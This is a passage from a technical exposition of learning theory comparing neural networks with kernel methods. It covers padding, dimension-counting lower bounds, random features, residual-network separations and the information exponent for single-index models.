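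If r and κ stay fixed, the visible factors rᵖ and κ^(2p) remain polynomial in d even for p of order log d. The hidden factors may require p to grow more slowly for the bound to stay polynomial, and finding out how slowly would require tracking p through the proof. If r also grows, say as d^0.1, then rᵖ is d^(0.1p) and the upper bound for the network is no longer polynomial.

The exponent can also depend on the allowed error. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani and colleagues consider a target that is a single neuron, σ(⟨w*, x⟩). Under some conditions on σ, gradient descent reaches an error of order (d log d)/n from n examples. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, a kernel method whose kernel favours no direction can fit only the part of σ that polynomials of degree ℓ capture.

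For the ReLU function, the part beyond degree 2 accounts for 3.3% of the target's variance, the part beyond degree 4 for 1.4%, and the part beyond degree 6 for 0.8%. Such a kernel method therefore needs about d⁶ examples to get the error below 1% of the variance. For any fixed ε the exponent is constant, so the gap is polynomial. But the exponent grows without limit as ε shrinks, and Valiant's definition requires time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, so by that standard these kernel methods are inefficient on a single neuron.

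Allen-Zhu and Li's super-polynomial result also comes from a growing exponent. Their target functions have L layers and degree 2^L, and kernel methods need d^Ω(2^L) examples or steps to learn them, where Ω hides a constant factor. The exponent grows because L increases with d, although more slowly than log log d. If L were constant, the lower bound would be a fixed power of d.

### Padding

Changing the dimension while keeping the same functions can also change a separation's label. Suppose that on a class of functions of m bits, a network takes 2^√m steps and kernel methods need 2ᵐ. Both running times are super-polynomial in m, so neither learner is efficient and the gap fits neither definition.

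Now append dummy bits that have no effect on the label until each input has d = 2^√m bits in total. Since √m = log₂ d, the kernel methods need

2ᵐ = 2^((log₂ d)²) = d^(log₂ d)

steps, which is super-polynomial in d. The network takes about d steps if it skips the dummy bits, and at most about d² if it reads them all.

| Real bits m | Dummy bits | Total d | Network steps | Kernel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
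| 25 | 7 | 32 | 32 | 3.4 × 10⁷ = d⁵ |
| 100 | 924 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ = d¹⁰ |
| 400 | 1,048,176 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ = d²⁰ |

This is padding. Both learners take as long as before, but we now compare their running times with d instead of m.

Padding works only if the dummy bits don't make the problem easier for the kernel method. A feature map for the padded problem takes inputs (x, z), where x holds the real bits and z the dummy bits. Setting z to all zeros gives a feature map for the original problem with no more features. So if the original class needs 2ᵐ features, the padded class does too.

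*Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) proves a similar result for learners that choose which inputs to have labeled. The target functions have the form f(x, z) = g(x), where g is picked at random from all functions of m bits and z consists of dummy bits that don't affect the label. When m = 20, a learner that requests 1,000 labels has less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of reaching 60% accuracy, regardless of how many dummy bits there are or how its predictor uses them.

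Padding produces a super-polynomial gap only if the slower running time exceeds every fixed power of the faster one, meaning that log T_B / log T_A grows without limit. In the toy case, this ratio is m/√m = √m. If the network instead took 2^(m/2) steps and the kernel methods 2ᵐ, padding to d = 2^(m/2) would give running times of d and d², which is only a polynomial gap.

Too much padding removes the super-polynomial separation. With d = 2ᵐ in the toy case, the kernel methods need only d steps, which is polynomial in d. Whether a gap counts as super-polynomial therefore depends partly on how large the theorist declares the problem to be.

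Patel and Barzilai both use this kind of rescaling in their 2026 proofs. Padding can also serve the more routine purpose of covering input lengths that a construction skips. In *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026), the construction behind one lower bound produces inputs with m² + m bits, which is 110 for m = 10 and 132 for m = 11. Adding a few dummy bits extends the bound to the dimensions in between.

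### Gaps in representation

Many theorems about the power of depth, known as depth separations, concern only what a network can compute. For example, Matus Telgarsky proved in 2016 that networks with n layers and polynomial width can compute certain functions of a fixed number of inputs, while networks with about n^(1/3) layers need exponential width. These theorems give a class of functions and a lower bound for shallow networks, but no upper bound on the time any learner takes to find the deep network.

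Sometimes no such bound exists for gradient descent. Telgarsky's function is a sawtooth that folds the interval [0, 1] back on itself once per stage, so the number of teeth doubles each time and reaches hundreds of millions after thirty stages. Malach and colleagues prove, under technical conditions on the starting weights, that gradient descent cannot learn this function even on a network deep enough to represent it. After polynomially many steps, the loss differs from its initial value by at most a super-polynomially small amount.

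They prove that if three-layer networks of a certain size cannot do even slightly better than a trivial predictor on some target, then gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn that target either. The most extreme depth separations are therefore not evidence that training benefits from depth. Such evidence requires a target that is hard for the shallow network to approximate but that gradient descent can still learn with a deeper one. The ball indicators of Safran and Lee are an example, with a representation result giving the lower bound for the shallow network and a separate proof showing that training the deeper one succeeds.

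### Gaps in the number of examples

A lower bound on the number of examples is also a lower bound on running time, but a proof that few examples are enough for the network does not give an upper bound on its training time.

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) has a gap of this sort between the tangent kernel and the network that best fits the data. On parities of k bits, the gap is exponential in k for a fixed number of examples. In the experiments, training failed on one of the targets for reasons the paper calls "algorithmic, not statistical". The paper then switched the comparison to a parity of 4 bits out of 30, which SGD can learn.

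Learning from fewer examples can even take longer. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) build a class around satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding true/false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Each target has one hidden formula φ with v variables. The label of an input (φ, i) is the i-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of the first solution to φ, and all other inputs are labeled 0.

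A single example (φ, i) with label 1 reveals φ. This determines the whole target, but to compute it the learner still has to solve φ, which can take exponential time. With a number of examples proportional to v, the learner can copy most of the encoded solution from the labels and predict well without solving φ. The paper proves that if satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, a constant factor more examples can reduce the running time from exponential to linear.

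### Why the lower bounds cover only some learners

None of these theorems gives a lower bound against all algorithms. In a super-polynomial separation, such a bound would contradict the upper bound, which gives an efficient algorithm. The family F has to exclude the network, and it usually excludes many other algorithms too.

A stronger result would show that a class is hard for every learner, or that only something like a deep network can learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li write that they know of no other simple algorithm that learns their class in polynomial time, and they suggest that neither training one layer at a time nor applying a kernel method repeatedly would work. Their lower bounds cover only kernel methods, regression on prescribed features, and certain two-layer networks.

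As Servedio points out, proving hardness for all efficient learners requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every class of polynomial-size circuits is efficiently learnable, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find a circuit that fits the data by working out its description one bit at a time. Checking a proposed circuit against the data is quick, so whether some fitting circuit has a description that begins with 0 is an NP question. The answer fixes the first bit, and similar questions fix the rest, so a description of s bits takes about s questions.

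P ≠ NP by itself seems to be too weak an assumption to prove hardness for learners that may output any efficient predictor. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao show that a large family of standard reductions cannot derive this hardness from P ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe that all its levels are different. Hardness results for such learners have therefore relied on stronger assumptions, such as the security of an encryption scheme.

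Blanc and colleagues avoid this barrier by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time. Their result uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This dimension determines how many examples a learner with unlimited time needs. The satisfiability class has VC dimension 1. If randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all NP problems, then there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no polynomial-time learner can learn from any constant number of examples. If randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve all NP problems, then polynomial-time learners can learn nearly all commonly studied classes from about the fewest examples the VC dimension allows.

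Lower bounds for restricted families do not depend on how hard anything is to compute. If a kernel method has too few features, no choice of weights gives an accurate predictor, so even unlimited running time would not help. However, such a bound can apply to a problem that another method solves easily. Barzilai gives the example of parities. A linear predictor needs 2^Ω(d) fixed features to represent all parities on d bits, but each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown subset of bits. With d = 1,000, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than 1,000 random examples in about a billion operations.

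## How lower bounds for kernel methods are proved

Most lower bounds for kernel methods come from counting dimensions. After n examples, a kernel method can only produce functions in an n-dimensional space. If the hypothesis class contains many more than n mutually uncorrelated functions, that space can come close to only a few of them. Wu and Long (2022), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*, trace the argument to a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron, who built exponentially many orthogonal functions out of two-layer networks. Věra Kůrková and Marcello Sanguineti worked out the argument for general function classes in 2002.

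### The counting argument

The argument treats functions as vectors. For two functions f and g of the input, let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over the input distribution, and let ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. Two functions are orthogonal if ⟨f, g⟩ = 0. For functions with values ±1, this means they agree on a random input with probability 1/2.

Suppose the class contains N orthonormal functions f₁, …, f_N. (From here on, N is the number of functions, not neurons.) A predictor that always outputs 0 has squared error 1 on each of them, so an error of 1 is the trivial baseline.

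1. Fix the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. By the representer theorem, the predictor lies in the span V of K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·). This space has dimension m ≤ n and does not depend on the target.
2. Choose functions e₁, …, e_m that span V, have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The function in V closest to f_j is the projection of f_j onto V. By Pythagoras's theorem its squared error is 1 − s_j, where s_j = ⟨f_j, e₁⟩² + … + ⟨f_j, e_m⟩². Call s_j the share of f_j that V captures.
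3. Add up s₁ + … + s_N, grouping the terms by eᵢ instead of by target. Each eᵢ contributes ⟨f₁, eᵢ⟩² + … + ⟨f_N, eᵢ⟩². These are the squared coordinates of eᵢ along N perpendicular directions, so they add up to at most ‖eᵢ‖² = 1. This is Bessel's inequality.
4. The total is therefore at most m, which is at most n. On average over the N targets, V captures a share of at most n/N, and the average squared error is at least 1 − n/N.

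The bound holds for every draw of the training inputs, so it also holds on average over draws. Therefore, at least one target in the class has expected error of at least 1 − n/N. The kernel can also be random, like the tangent kernel of a randomly initialized network, as long as its draw does not depend on the target.

Parities on uniform ±1 inputs are the standard example. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them, which averages to zero, so all parities are orthogonal. With d = 100, there are N = 3,921,225 parities of four bits. A kernel method with 10,000 examples captures at most 10,000/3,921,225, or about 0.26%, of the average target. It needs 1.96 million examples to reduce the average error to 0.5, and 3.5 million to reduce it to 0.1.

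Thirty examples almost always identify the target parity. A wrong parity matches each random label with probability 1/2, so the chance that any of the 3.9 million wrong ones matches all 30 labels is below 0.4%. A kernel method still can't use this information, because its predictor must lie in a 30-dimensional space.

The bound on the dimension is tight for this class. If V is the span of n of the parities, the error is 0 on those n and 1 on each of the others, so the average error is exactly 1 − n/N.

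The argument applies to any learning rule whose output lies in V. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) point out that, besides ridge regression, this includes minimizing the training loss under a limit on the length of w and taking the shortest w that fits the data. It does not include learning with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With one feature for every function in the class, a learner using that penalty can find the right function, so it learns any finite class as well as possible. But the kernel shortcut does not work with this penalty, so the learner would have to handle all 3.9 million features explicitly.

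A learner with p explicit features can only produce functions in a p-dimensional space, however much data it gets, so its average error over N orthonormal target functions is at least 1 − p/N. The tangent kernel of a network with P parameters has at most P + 1 features, the extra one being the output of the untrained network. A two-layer network of width 1,000 on 100 inputs has 101,000 parameters, so its tangent kernel captures at most 2.6% of a four-bit parity on average.

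### From a fixed exponent to a growing one

The number of parities of k bits is C(d, k), which is at least (d/k)ᵏ. For a fixed k, this grows like dᵏ, so the lower bound is polynomial. If k grows with d, the same formula gives a super-polynomial bound. For example, when k = log₂ d, C(d, k) is at least d^(log₂ d − log₂ log₂ d). The table gives the number of examples a kernel method needs before its average error can reach 0.5.

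| d | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = log₂ d, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,475 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁹ (k = 7) |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10²³ (k = 10) |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁴¹ (k = 13) |

On the kernel side, then, a super-polynomial bound is no harder to prove than a polynomial one.

### Targets that overlap

Few natural classes contain many exactly orthogonal functions, but the bound weakens only slightly if the functions are nearly orthogonal. Let G be the N × N matrix of the inner products ⟨f_i, f_j⟩. Without orthogonality, the sum in step 3 is at most the largest eigenvalue of G instead of 1. If every two distinct functions have an inner product of at most 1/(2N) in absolute value, this eigenvalue is at most 3/2 by Gershgorin's theorem. The captured share is then at most 1.5n/N.

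The statistical query (SQ) dimension of a class is, up to details of the definition, the largest N for which the class contains N such functions. Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to study learners that receive only approximate averages over the data. Kamath and colleagues use the smallest eigenvalue of G instead of the largest, and prove that if the error is well below the trivial error, the number of features must be at least a constant fraction of the SQ dimension.

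Wu and Long put a probability distribution on the targets and define a new kernel, k(x, z), as the average of f(x)f(z) over a random target f. The average error of the best p fixed features is exactly the sum of all the eigenvalues of k except the p largest. For N equally likely orthonormal targets, k has N eigenvalues equal to 1/N, so the sum is 1 − p/N, which is the counting bound. The formula does not require a list of orthogonal functions, and it also covers infinite families, such as all neurons with weights of a given length.

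For networks of ReLU neurons with inputs on a sphere, the worst-case squared error of any p fixed features is at least p^(−3/(d−1)), times a factor that shrinks only polynomially in d. At d = 100 the exponent is −1/33, so halving this bound takes about 8.6 billion times as many features. But for smooth activations, if each neuron's weights and bias have total size at most 1 and the activation's derivatives satisfy a certain condition, p fixed features can reduce the worst-case error to d/p. Networks therefore have little advantage on such targets, but the advantage returns when the weights grow like a power of d.

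### Random features

In the random features model, the p features are random functions chosen before training. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a linear target ⟨w*, x⟩, where w* is a unit vector, and features ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ that point in random directions. Every predictor is then a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of w₁, …, w_p. The projection of any fixed unit vector onto a random p-dimensional subspace has average squared length p/d, which is the counting formula with N = d. They prove that with p ≤ d/2 features the squared error is at least 1/4, except with exponentially small probability. Ordinary linear regression on the coordinates finds w* exactly from about d noiseless examples.

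Their main theorem is about a single ReLU neuron, max(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*, 0), with Gaussian inputs. The weight vector has length d³ and the bias b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in absolute value. The features can be almost anything, including deep networks with random weights or the functions K(xᵢ, ·) of a kernel method, provided their norms are not exponentially large. If a combination of p features with weights u₁, …, u_p has squared error 1/50 or less, then

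p × max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight has to be exponential in d. For arbitrary features the theorem holds for some w*. If the features first apply a random linear map to the input, as an untrained network does, it holds for every w* of that length.

ReLU neurons are too correlated with one another for a direct counting argument, so the proof combines them into functions that are less correlated. About 6d² shifted ReLUs in the same direction w add up to a zigzag wave, ψ(⟨w, x⟩). The wave has squared norm at least 1/6, but its squared correlation with any fixed function, averaged over random directions w, is exponentially small. A combination of features with moderate weights therefore fails to approximate almost every wave. If such combinations could fit every neuron in a wave accurately, their sum would fit the wave well.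 So at least one of the neurons cannot be fitted accurately, but the proof does not identify which one, and this is why b* is not explicit.

One of the theorem's three weaknesses is that it limits the size of the weights. The limit is there because many tiny correlations could add up if the weights were huge. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that it was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues removed it by counting dimensions, since the dimension of a space does not depend on the size of the weights.

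The scale of the target is a bigger problem. The labels can be of order d⁴, so the trivial squared error can be of order d⁸, and an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* rescales the theorem and finds that it rules out only relative errors below order 1/d⁸. At d = 100 that is about 10⁻¹⁶, which no practical application would need. The paper also notes that the lower bound requires a neuron with a bias, while the guarantees for gradient descent on a single neuron covered only neurons without one, so the two results together did not prove a separation. Wu and Long later proved a bound for random features that holds for any single ReLU neuron on the sphere, with no specially chosen bias and no limit on the output weights.

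### Bounds on the norm

The bound on p does not constrain a kernel with infinitely many features, and with more than N examples the bound on n does not constrain it either. The length of w still does. Scale the features so that ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ 1 for every input, and let B be the maximum allowed length of w. For a fixed accuracy, the standard guarantees for kernel methods require on the order of B² examples.

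Bessel's inequality also gives a lower bound on B. Let a_j be the average of f_j(x)φ(x), which is a vector with one entry per feature. The correlation of the predictor f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ with the target f_j is ⟨w, a_j⟩, which is at most B‖a_j‖. Applying Bessel's inequality to each feature separately and adding up gives

‖a₁‖² + … + ‖a_N‖² ≤ average of ‖φ(x)‖² ≤ 1.

The average of ‖a_j‖ is therefore at most 1/√N, and the average correlation is at most B/√N. Since the squared error is 1 − 2⟨f, f_j⟩ + ‖f‖², its average over the targets is at least 1 − 2B/√N.

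For four-bit parities at d = 100, √N is about 1,980. With B = 100, the average error is at least 0.89. Fitting every target exactly requires a correlation of 1, so B must be at least 1,980 and B² at least 3.9 million, which matches the bound from the dimension count.

*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* proves a similar bound using random projection. The projection reduces the kernel to order B²/γ² features, where γ is the improvement over the trivial predictor, and preserves at least half of that improvement. A dimension-counting argument then shows that B² must be at least of order γ³N. For small γ, this is weaker than the bound of γ²N/4 from the direct argument.

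### Ruling out even a slight advantage

The counting bound is unusually strong because it limits even small improvements on the trivial error of 1. To bring the squared error of every target down to 1 − γ, a kernel method needs n ≥ γN examples. If N is super-polynomial and n is polynomial, n/N is smaller than one over any polynomial. With k = log₂ d and d = 1,000, a million examples reduce the squared error, averaged over the parities, by less than 10⁻¹⁷.

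A class can have this property and still not give a separation. Malach and colleagues prove that, when the input distribution is known, some kernel with polynomially many features and polynomial weights gains an inverse-polynomial advantage on every target if and only if some efficient SQ algorithm does. So if all such kernels are no better than guessing on a class, no efficient learner that relies on approximate averages can learn the class either, and this includes networks trained with slightly inaccurate gradients.

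A separation for such learners has to either let the kernel do slightly better than a trivial predictor or let the input distribution vary with the target. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* contains examples of both. In one, a fraction 1 − α of the inputs are uniform and the rest come from a distribution in which each bit is biased towards 1. The targets are no longer orthogonal, but the squared error on the mixture is at least 1 − α times the error on the uniform part. With p features, the average error is therefore at least (1 − α)(1 − p/N). For α = 0.01, four-bit parities at d = 100 and 10,000 features, this bound is about 0.987. The biased inputs may reduce the kernel's error, but by at most about 1%.

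These lower bounds are for squared error, and a predictor with large squared error can still classify well. For example, a predictor could have the right sign on every input, with size 1 on most inputs but 100,000 on one input in 10,000. It classifies perfectly, yet even after the best rescaling, its squared error is only 0.012% lower than that of predicting zero everywhere. The counting argument cannot rule out such predictors. Kamath and colleagues note that proving a comparably strong bound on misclassification by the same technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity, so such a bound is probably much harder to prove.

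Malach and colleagues prove a partial result by limiting the weights. They use the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), which is zero only if the prediction has the right sign and size at least 1. The trivial predictor, f = 0, has loss 1. For p features with values between −1 and 1 and weights of length at most B, they show that the average loss is at least 1 − √(5p)·B/s^(1/12), where s is the SQ dimension. The twelfth root makes this bound weak for moderate s. With 1,000 features and B = 10, it is trivial until s passes about 10³⁴, which for the class of all parities requires 114 bits. But it still rules out any inverse-polynomial advantage when s is super-polynomial. The bound excludes classification by a clear margin, but not correct signs with very small margins.

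### Probabilistic dimension

Another measure of a class is the smallest number of fixed features that can represent every function in it exactly. When only the signs have to match, this number is called the dimension complexity, or sign-rank. Kamath and colleagues argue that it is the wrong quantity for proving limits on learning, because a learner only has to approximate the target and its features are often random in practice.

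Their alternative is the probabilistic dimension. For a fixed input distribution and error ε, this is the smallest p for which p features can be drawn at random, without knowing the target, so that for every target in the class, the best linear predictor on those features has error at most ε, averaged over the draw.

A kernel method that reaches error ε on every target needs at least as many examples as the probabilistic dimension, because drawing n random inputs and forming K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·) gives n random features. In the other direction, for losses that are bounded or change at a bounded rate, a linear learner with random features reaches error ε with on the order of p/ε² examples, where p is the probabilistic dimension for error ε/2. When the input distribution is known, the probabilistic dimension therefore gives both upper and lower limits on what fixed features can do. For squared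 error, the orthogonality argument gives a lower bound on this dimension. For the class of all 2ᵈ parities on uniform inputs, the bound is (1 − ε)·2ᵈ if the trivial error is 1.

Representing a class exactly can take far more features than approximating it. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2ᵈ functions of d bits, all decision lists (chains of if-then rules) whose conditions are conjunctions of separate variables. Matching the sign of every function on every input takes 2^Ω(d^(1/4)) features. But a random map with O(d⁴/ε) features achieves misclassification error ε on every target and every input distribution, because each input is wrong in at most a small fraction of the maps, even though every map gets some inputs wrong. An exponential lower bound for exact representation therefore does not show that kernel methods with random features fail.

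Knowing the input distribution can help even more. The same paper gives another class of 2ᵈ functions for which on the order of 1/ε² features are enough under any known distribution, regardless of d, while exact representation needs 2^Ω(d). The class has VC dimension 2, so for any given distribution, every function in the class is within ε of some function on a short list. The learner can use that list as its features, but the list changes with the distribution.

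### What the argument leaves open

The bound holds for the average target, and hence for the worst one, but not necessarily for a particular one, since a kernel whose only feature is f_j learns f_j from one example. Even without such a tailored feature, a kernel could capture more than 10% of each of up to 100,000 of the 3.9 million targets in the four-bit parity case with 10,000 examples.

A lower bound can be proved for a single target if the kernel has enough symmetry. Suppose that K(x, z) does not change when we shuffle the coordinates of x and z in the same way. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network has this property if the distribution of the initial weights does not depend on the order of the input coordinates. On uniform inputs, such a kernel has the same expected error on every parity of k bits, so the lower bound on the average error over these parities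 holds for each of them. A similar argument works for rotation-invariant kernels on Gaussian or spherical inputs.

Which class is hard also depends on the input distribution, because the distribution determines which functions are orthogonal. For example, if exactly one of the d input bits is always −1, the parity of any k bits equals their sum minus (k − 1), which is a linear function. All 2ᵈ parities then lie in a space of d + 1 dimensions, so the exponential lower bound no longer holds.

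If the input distribution changes with the target, the training inputs carry information about the target. The space V is then no longer the same for all targets, so the argument does not directly bound the number of examples. The bounds on p and B can still hold because they involve only the feature map. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* uses this approach for a class of parities in which the inputs reveal the relevant bits.

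Practitioners usually use the labels to choose a kernel, for instance by trying several and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Choosing among a few kernels makes little difference. The best of the M spaces captures no more than all of them together, so the average captured share is at most Mn/N. In the example, trying 20 kernels raises the limit from 0.26% to 5.1%. But if the kernel has many adjustable parameters, M can be so large that the bound is vacuous. If the learner can use the labels to find the four relevant bits out of 100, a kernel on those bits needs at most 16 features. The tangent kernel at a network's trained weights can also match the trained network, but finding those weights requires training the network.

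The argument also doesn't apply to kernel methods run in stages, where the output of one fit becomes an input to the next, because the second kernel then depends on the labels through the first fit. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that applying a kernel method twice can simulate the learner in their 2019 paper. For their newer class, they argue informally that repetition should fail. With a constant number of stages, at least one stage would have to learn a polynomial of growing degree in d^Ω(1) variables. If the number of stages grows, errors in the early fits would carry over to the later ones.

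## Polynomial separations between networks and kernels

The counting argument proves only the kernel side of a separation. Most theorems that also show that training a network succeeds in less time compare two polynomial running times. The network's advantage usually comes from a small hidden structure in the target, such as a single direction, which gradient descent can find from the labels.

### A three-layer residual network

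Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, compared kernel methods with a small residual network (ResNet), in which a skip connection adds the output of the first hidden layer to that of the second. The targets have the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F and G each output k numbers and α is small. F is the base signal, and αG(F(x)) is a correction that is more complicated but contributes less.

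For the lower bound, the inputs are d random signs s₁, …, s_d, up to scaling, and each target has k hidden positions i₁, …, i_k. Output j of the target is the sign at position i_j plus α times the parity (product) of all k hidden signs. A linear fit learns the individual signs but misses the parity, which leaves a squared error of kα². By the counting argument, any kernel method with at most C(d, k)/1000 examples has squared error above α²/16 on at least 99% of these targets.

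SGD on the residual network reaches a squared error of 2^(O(k))·α⁴ using about k²d/α⁸ examples. For constant k and α = d^(−0.1), it reaches an error below α^3.9 with about d^1.8 examples, while kernel methods need more than d^(0.9k) examples to reach an error below α²/16.

The network can do this because the first hidden layer learns F, which is linear here, so the second only has to learn G as a function of k numbers instead of d. The first layer's version of F is off by about α, since it cannot account for the correction. Applying αG to inputs that are off by α gives an error of order α², or α⁴ when squared, and the proof does not establish a smaller error than this.

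With α = d^(−0.1), the network's guarantee of α^3.9 is smaller than the kernel bound of α²/16 only once d exceeds about two million. But the network's advantage can appear in much lower dimension. In an experiment with 30 input bits, 15 outputs, α = 0.3 and 500 examples, the correction was a parity of eight bits. Of the methods that Allen-Zhu and Li compared, which included kernels and fully connected networks, only the residual network learned any of it. When they made the correction larger than the base signal, the residual network learned almost none of it either.

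The task does not require a neural network, however. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li describe a two-round kernel method that achieves the same error. The first round learns an approximation F′ that is within α of F. The second takes both x and F′(x) as inputs and fits F(x) + αG(F′(x)) with an error of order α². In 2019 they had argued that training the first layer, freezing it and then training the second could not give their result, because the second layer would receive only the inaccurate F′. The two-round method avoids this problem because its second round also receives x.

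They also note that the intermediate features in the 2019 class are not really hidden, because the outputs contain them. In the hard example, the sign of output j is the hidden bit at position i_j, since α < 1. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, a learner that compares these signs with the input bits finds all four positions from 20 examples with probability above 99%.

For constant k, the network's running time and the kernel bound are both polynomial in d, and the gap between them grows with k. The network's running time is polynomial in d, 2ᵏ and 1/α, and α has to be below 2^(−O(k)), so the time stays polynomial in d for k up to order log d. When k is of order log d, the kernel bound is super-polynomial. But such a target has log d outputs, and α² is one over a polynomial in d, so the kernels fail only on a vanishing part of the target.

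### A single neuron

The ResNet lower bound covers most targets in a large class, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues determine the error of a kernel method on each individual target in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning K(x, z) depends only on the angle between x and z. Tangent kernels of fully connected networks have this property at any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance within each layer.

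On the sphere in d-dimensional space, the number of independent polynomials of degree k, not counting combinations that lower degrees already cover, grows like dᵏ/k!. At d = 100 there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2, 171,600 of degree 3 and 4,416,225 of degree 4. A rotation-invariant kernel must give the same weight to all polynomials of the same degree, and for degree k this weight is typically of order d^(−k).

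In ridge regression, the high-degree part of the kernel acts like an extra penalty of constant size, so the method learns the degree-k part of the target once n·d^(−k) is large. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), it fits the part of degree up to ℓ almost perfectly and learns none of the rest. No other choice of weights on K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·) does noticeably better. Ridge regression performs this well even when its penalty is so small that it fits the training labels almost exactly.

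For instance, the function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, but with far fewer than d³ examples, these kernel methods predict it no better than a constant function does. When d = 1,000, d³ is a billion, and Gaussian elimination with that many examples would take about 10²⁷ operations.

In the separation for a single neuron σ(⟨w*, x⟩), the upper bound of about d log d examples comes from earlier work by Song Mei, Yu Bai and Andrea Montanari. They trained one neuron with the same activation, so training only had to find the d entries of w*. An increasing σ helps because the labels then rise in the direction of w*. A kernel method cannot exploit having only one direction to find.

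As the ReLU example showed, this gap is polynomial for any fixed error and grows only as the error shrinks. An activation with no low-degree part would give a large gap even at moderate errors, but only if gradient descent could still learn it efficiently. Removing the low-degree part also removes the signal that gradient descent starts from.

### When the inputs have structure too

Inputs on a sphere vary equally in every direction, which is the worst case for these kernels. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani and colleagues let the inputs vary more in the directions that matter. The target depends only on d₀ = d^η hidden directions, with η between 0 and 1, and the inputs have d^κ times as much variance along them as along the others. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if the input dimension were

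d_eff = d^max(1−κ, η),

so it needs about d_eff^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ.

This example uses a target of degree 4, with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, so η = 0.4. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Variance ratio | κ | d_eff | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 0.3 | 128 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 64 | 0.6 | 16 | 65,536 |

In the last row, the kernel method does about as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions in advance. Increasing the variance along them further would not improve the result in this formula.

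For networks, the paper proves only that the target can be approximated with a number of neurons that depends on d₀ but not on κ. It does not prove that training finds such a network. In simulations with these values of d and d₀, a trained network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower test error than its tangent kernel. Both errors rose as κ fell, but the kernel's rose much faster.

The same trade-off may explain why kernels do well on some image tasks. Most of the variance in ordinary pictures is in the low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), and the labels also depend mainly on these. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the labels depended on the remaining detail. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), the tangent kernels lost accuracy much faster than the networks.

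The size of a polynomial gap therefore depends on both the inputs and the target. Here the kernel's exponent for degree ℓ can range from ηℓ to ℓ. Raising ℓ widens the gap as long as d_eff exceeds d₀, but the number of neurons in the approximation theorem also grows with ℓ.

### One hidden direction and the information exponent

In a single-index model, the label is g(⟨w*, x⟩) for an unknown unit vector w* and a function g of one variable, called the link function. The inputs are Gaussian, with d independent coordinates of variance 1. How fast gradient descent finds w* depends on the expansion of g in Hermite polynomials, which begin

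He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t.

The Hermite polynomials He_k are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The information exponent p of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which He_k appears in the expansion of g.

To see why p matters, let m = ⟨w, w*⟩ be the overlap between a neuron's unit weight vector w and the hidden direction w*. At a random start, |m| is about 1/√d. The He_k parts of the neuron and the label have a correlation proportional to mᵏ, and parts of different order are uncorrelated. When m is small, the lowest order, p, dominates, so the signal scales as mᵖ. With d = 10,000 and p = 3, the signal at a random start is about one in a million.

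A rough calculation gives the number of steps for one-pass SGD, which uses each example once:

1. A step with learning rate η raises m by about η·m^(p−1) on average, since the slope of mᵖ is proportional to m^(p−1).
2. The step also adds noise of length about η√d to w. Scaling w back to length 1 then lowers m by about η²dm/2.
3. The gain exceeds this loss only if η is at most of order m^(p−2)/d, which is d^(−p/2) at the start.
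4. Doubling m takes about m^(2−p)/η steps, or d^(p−1).

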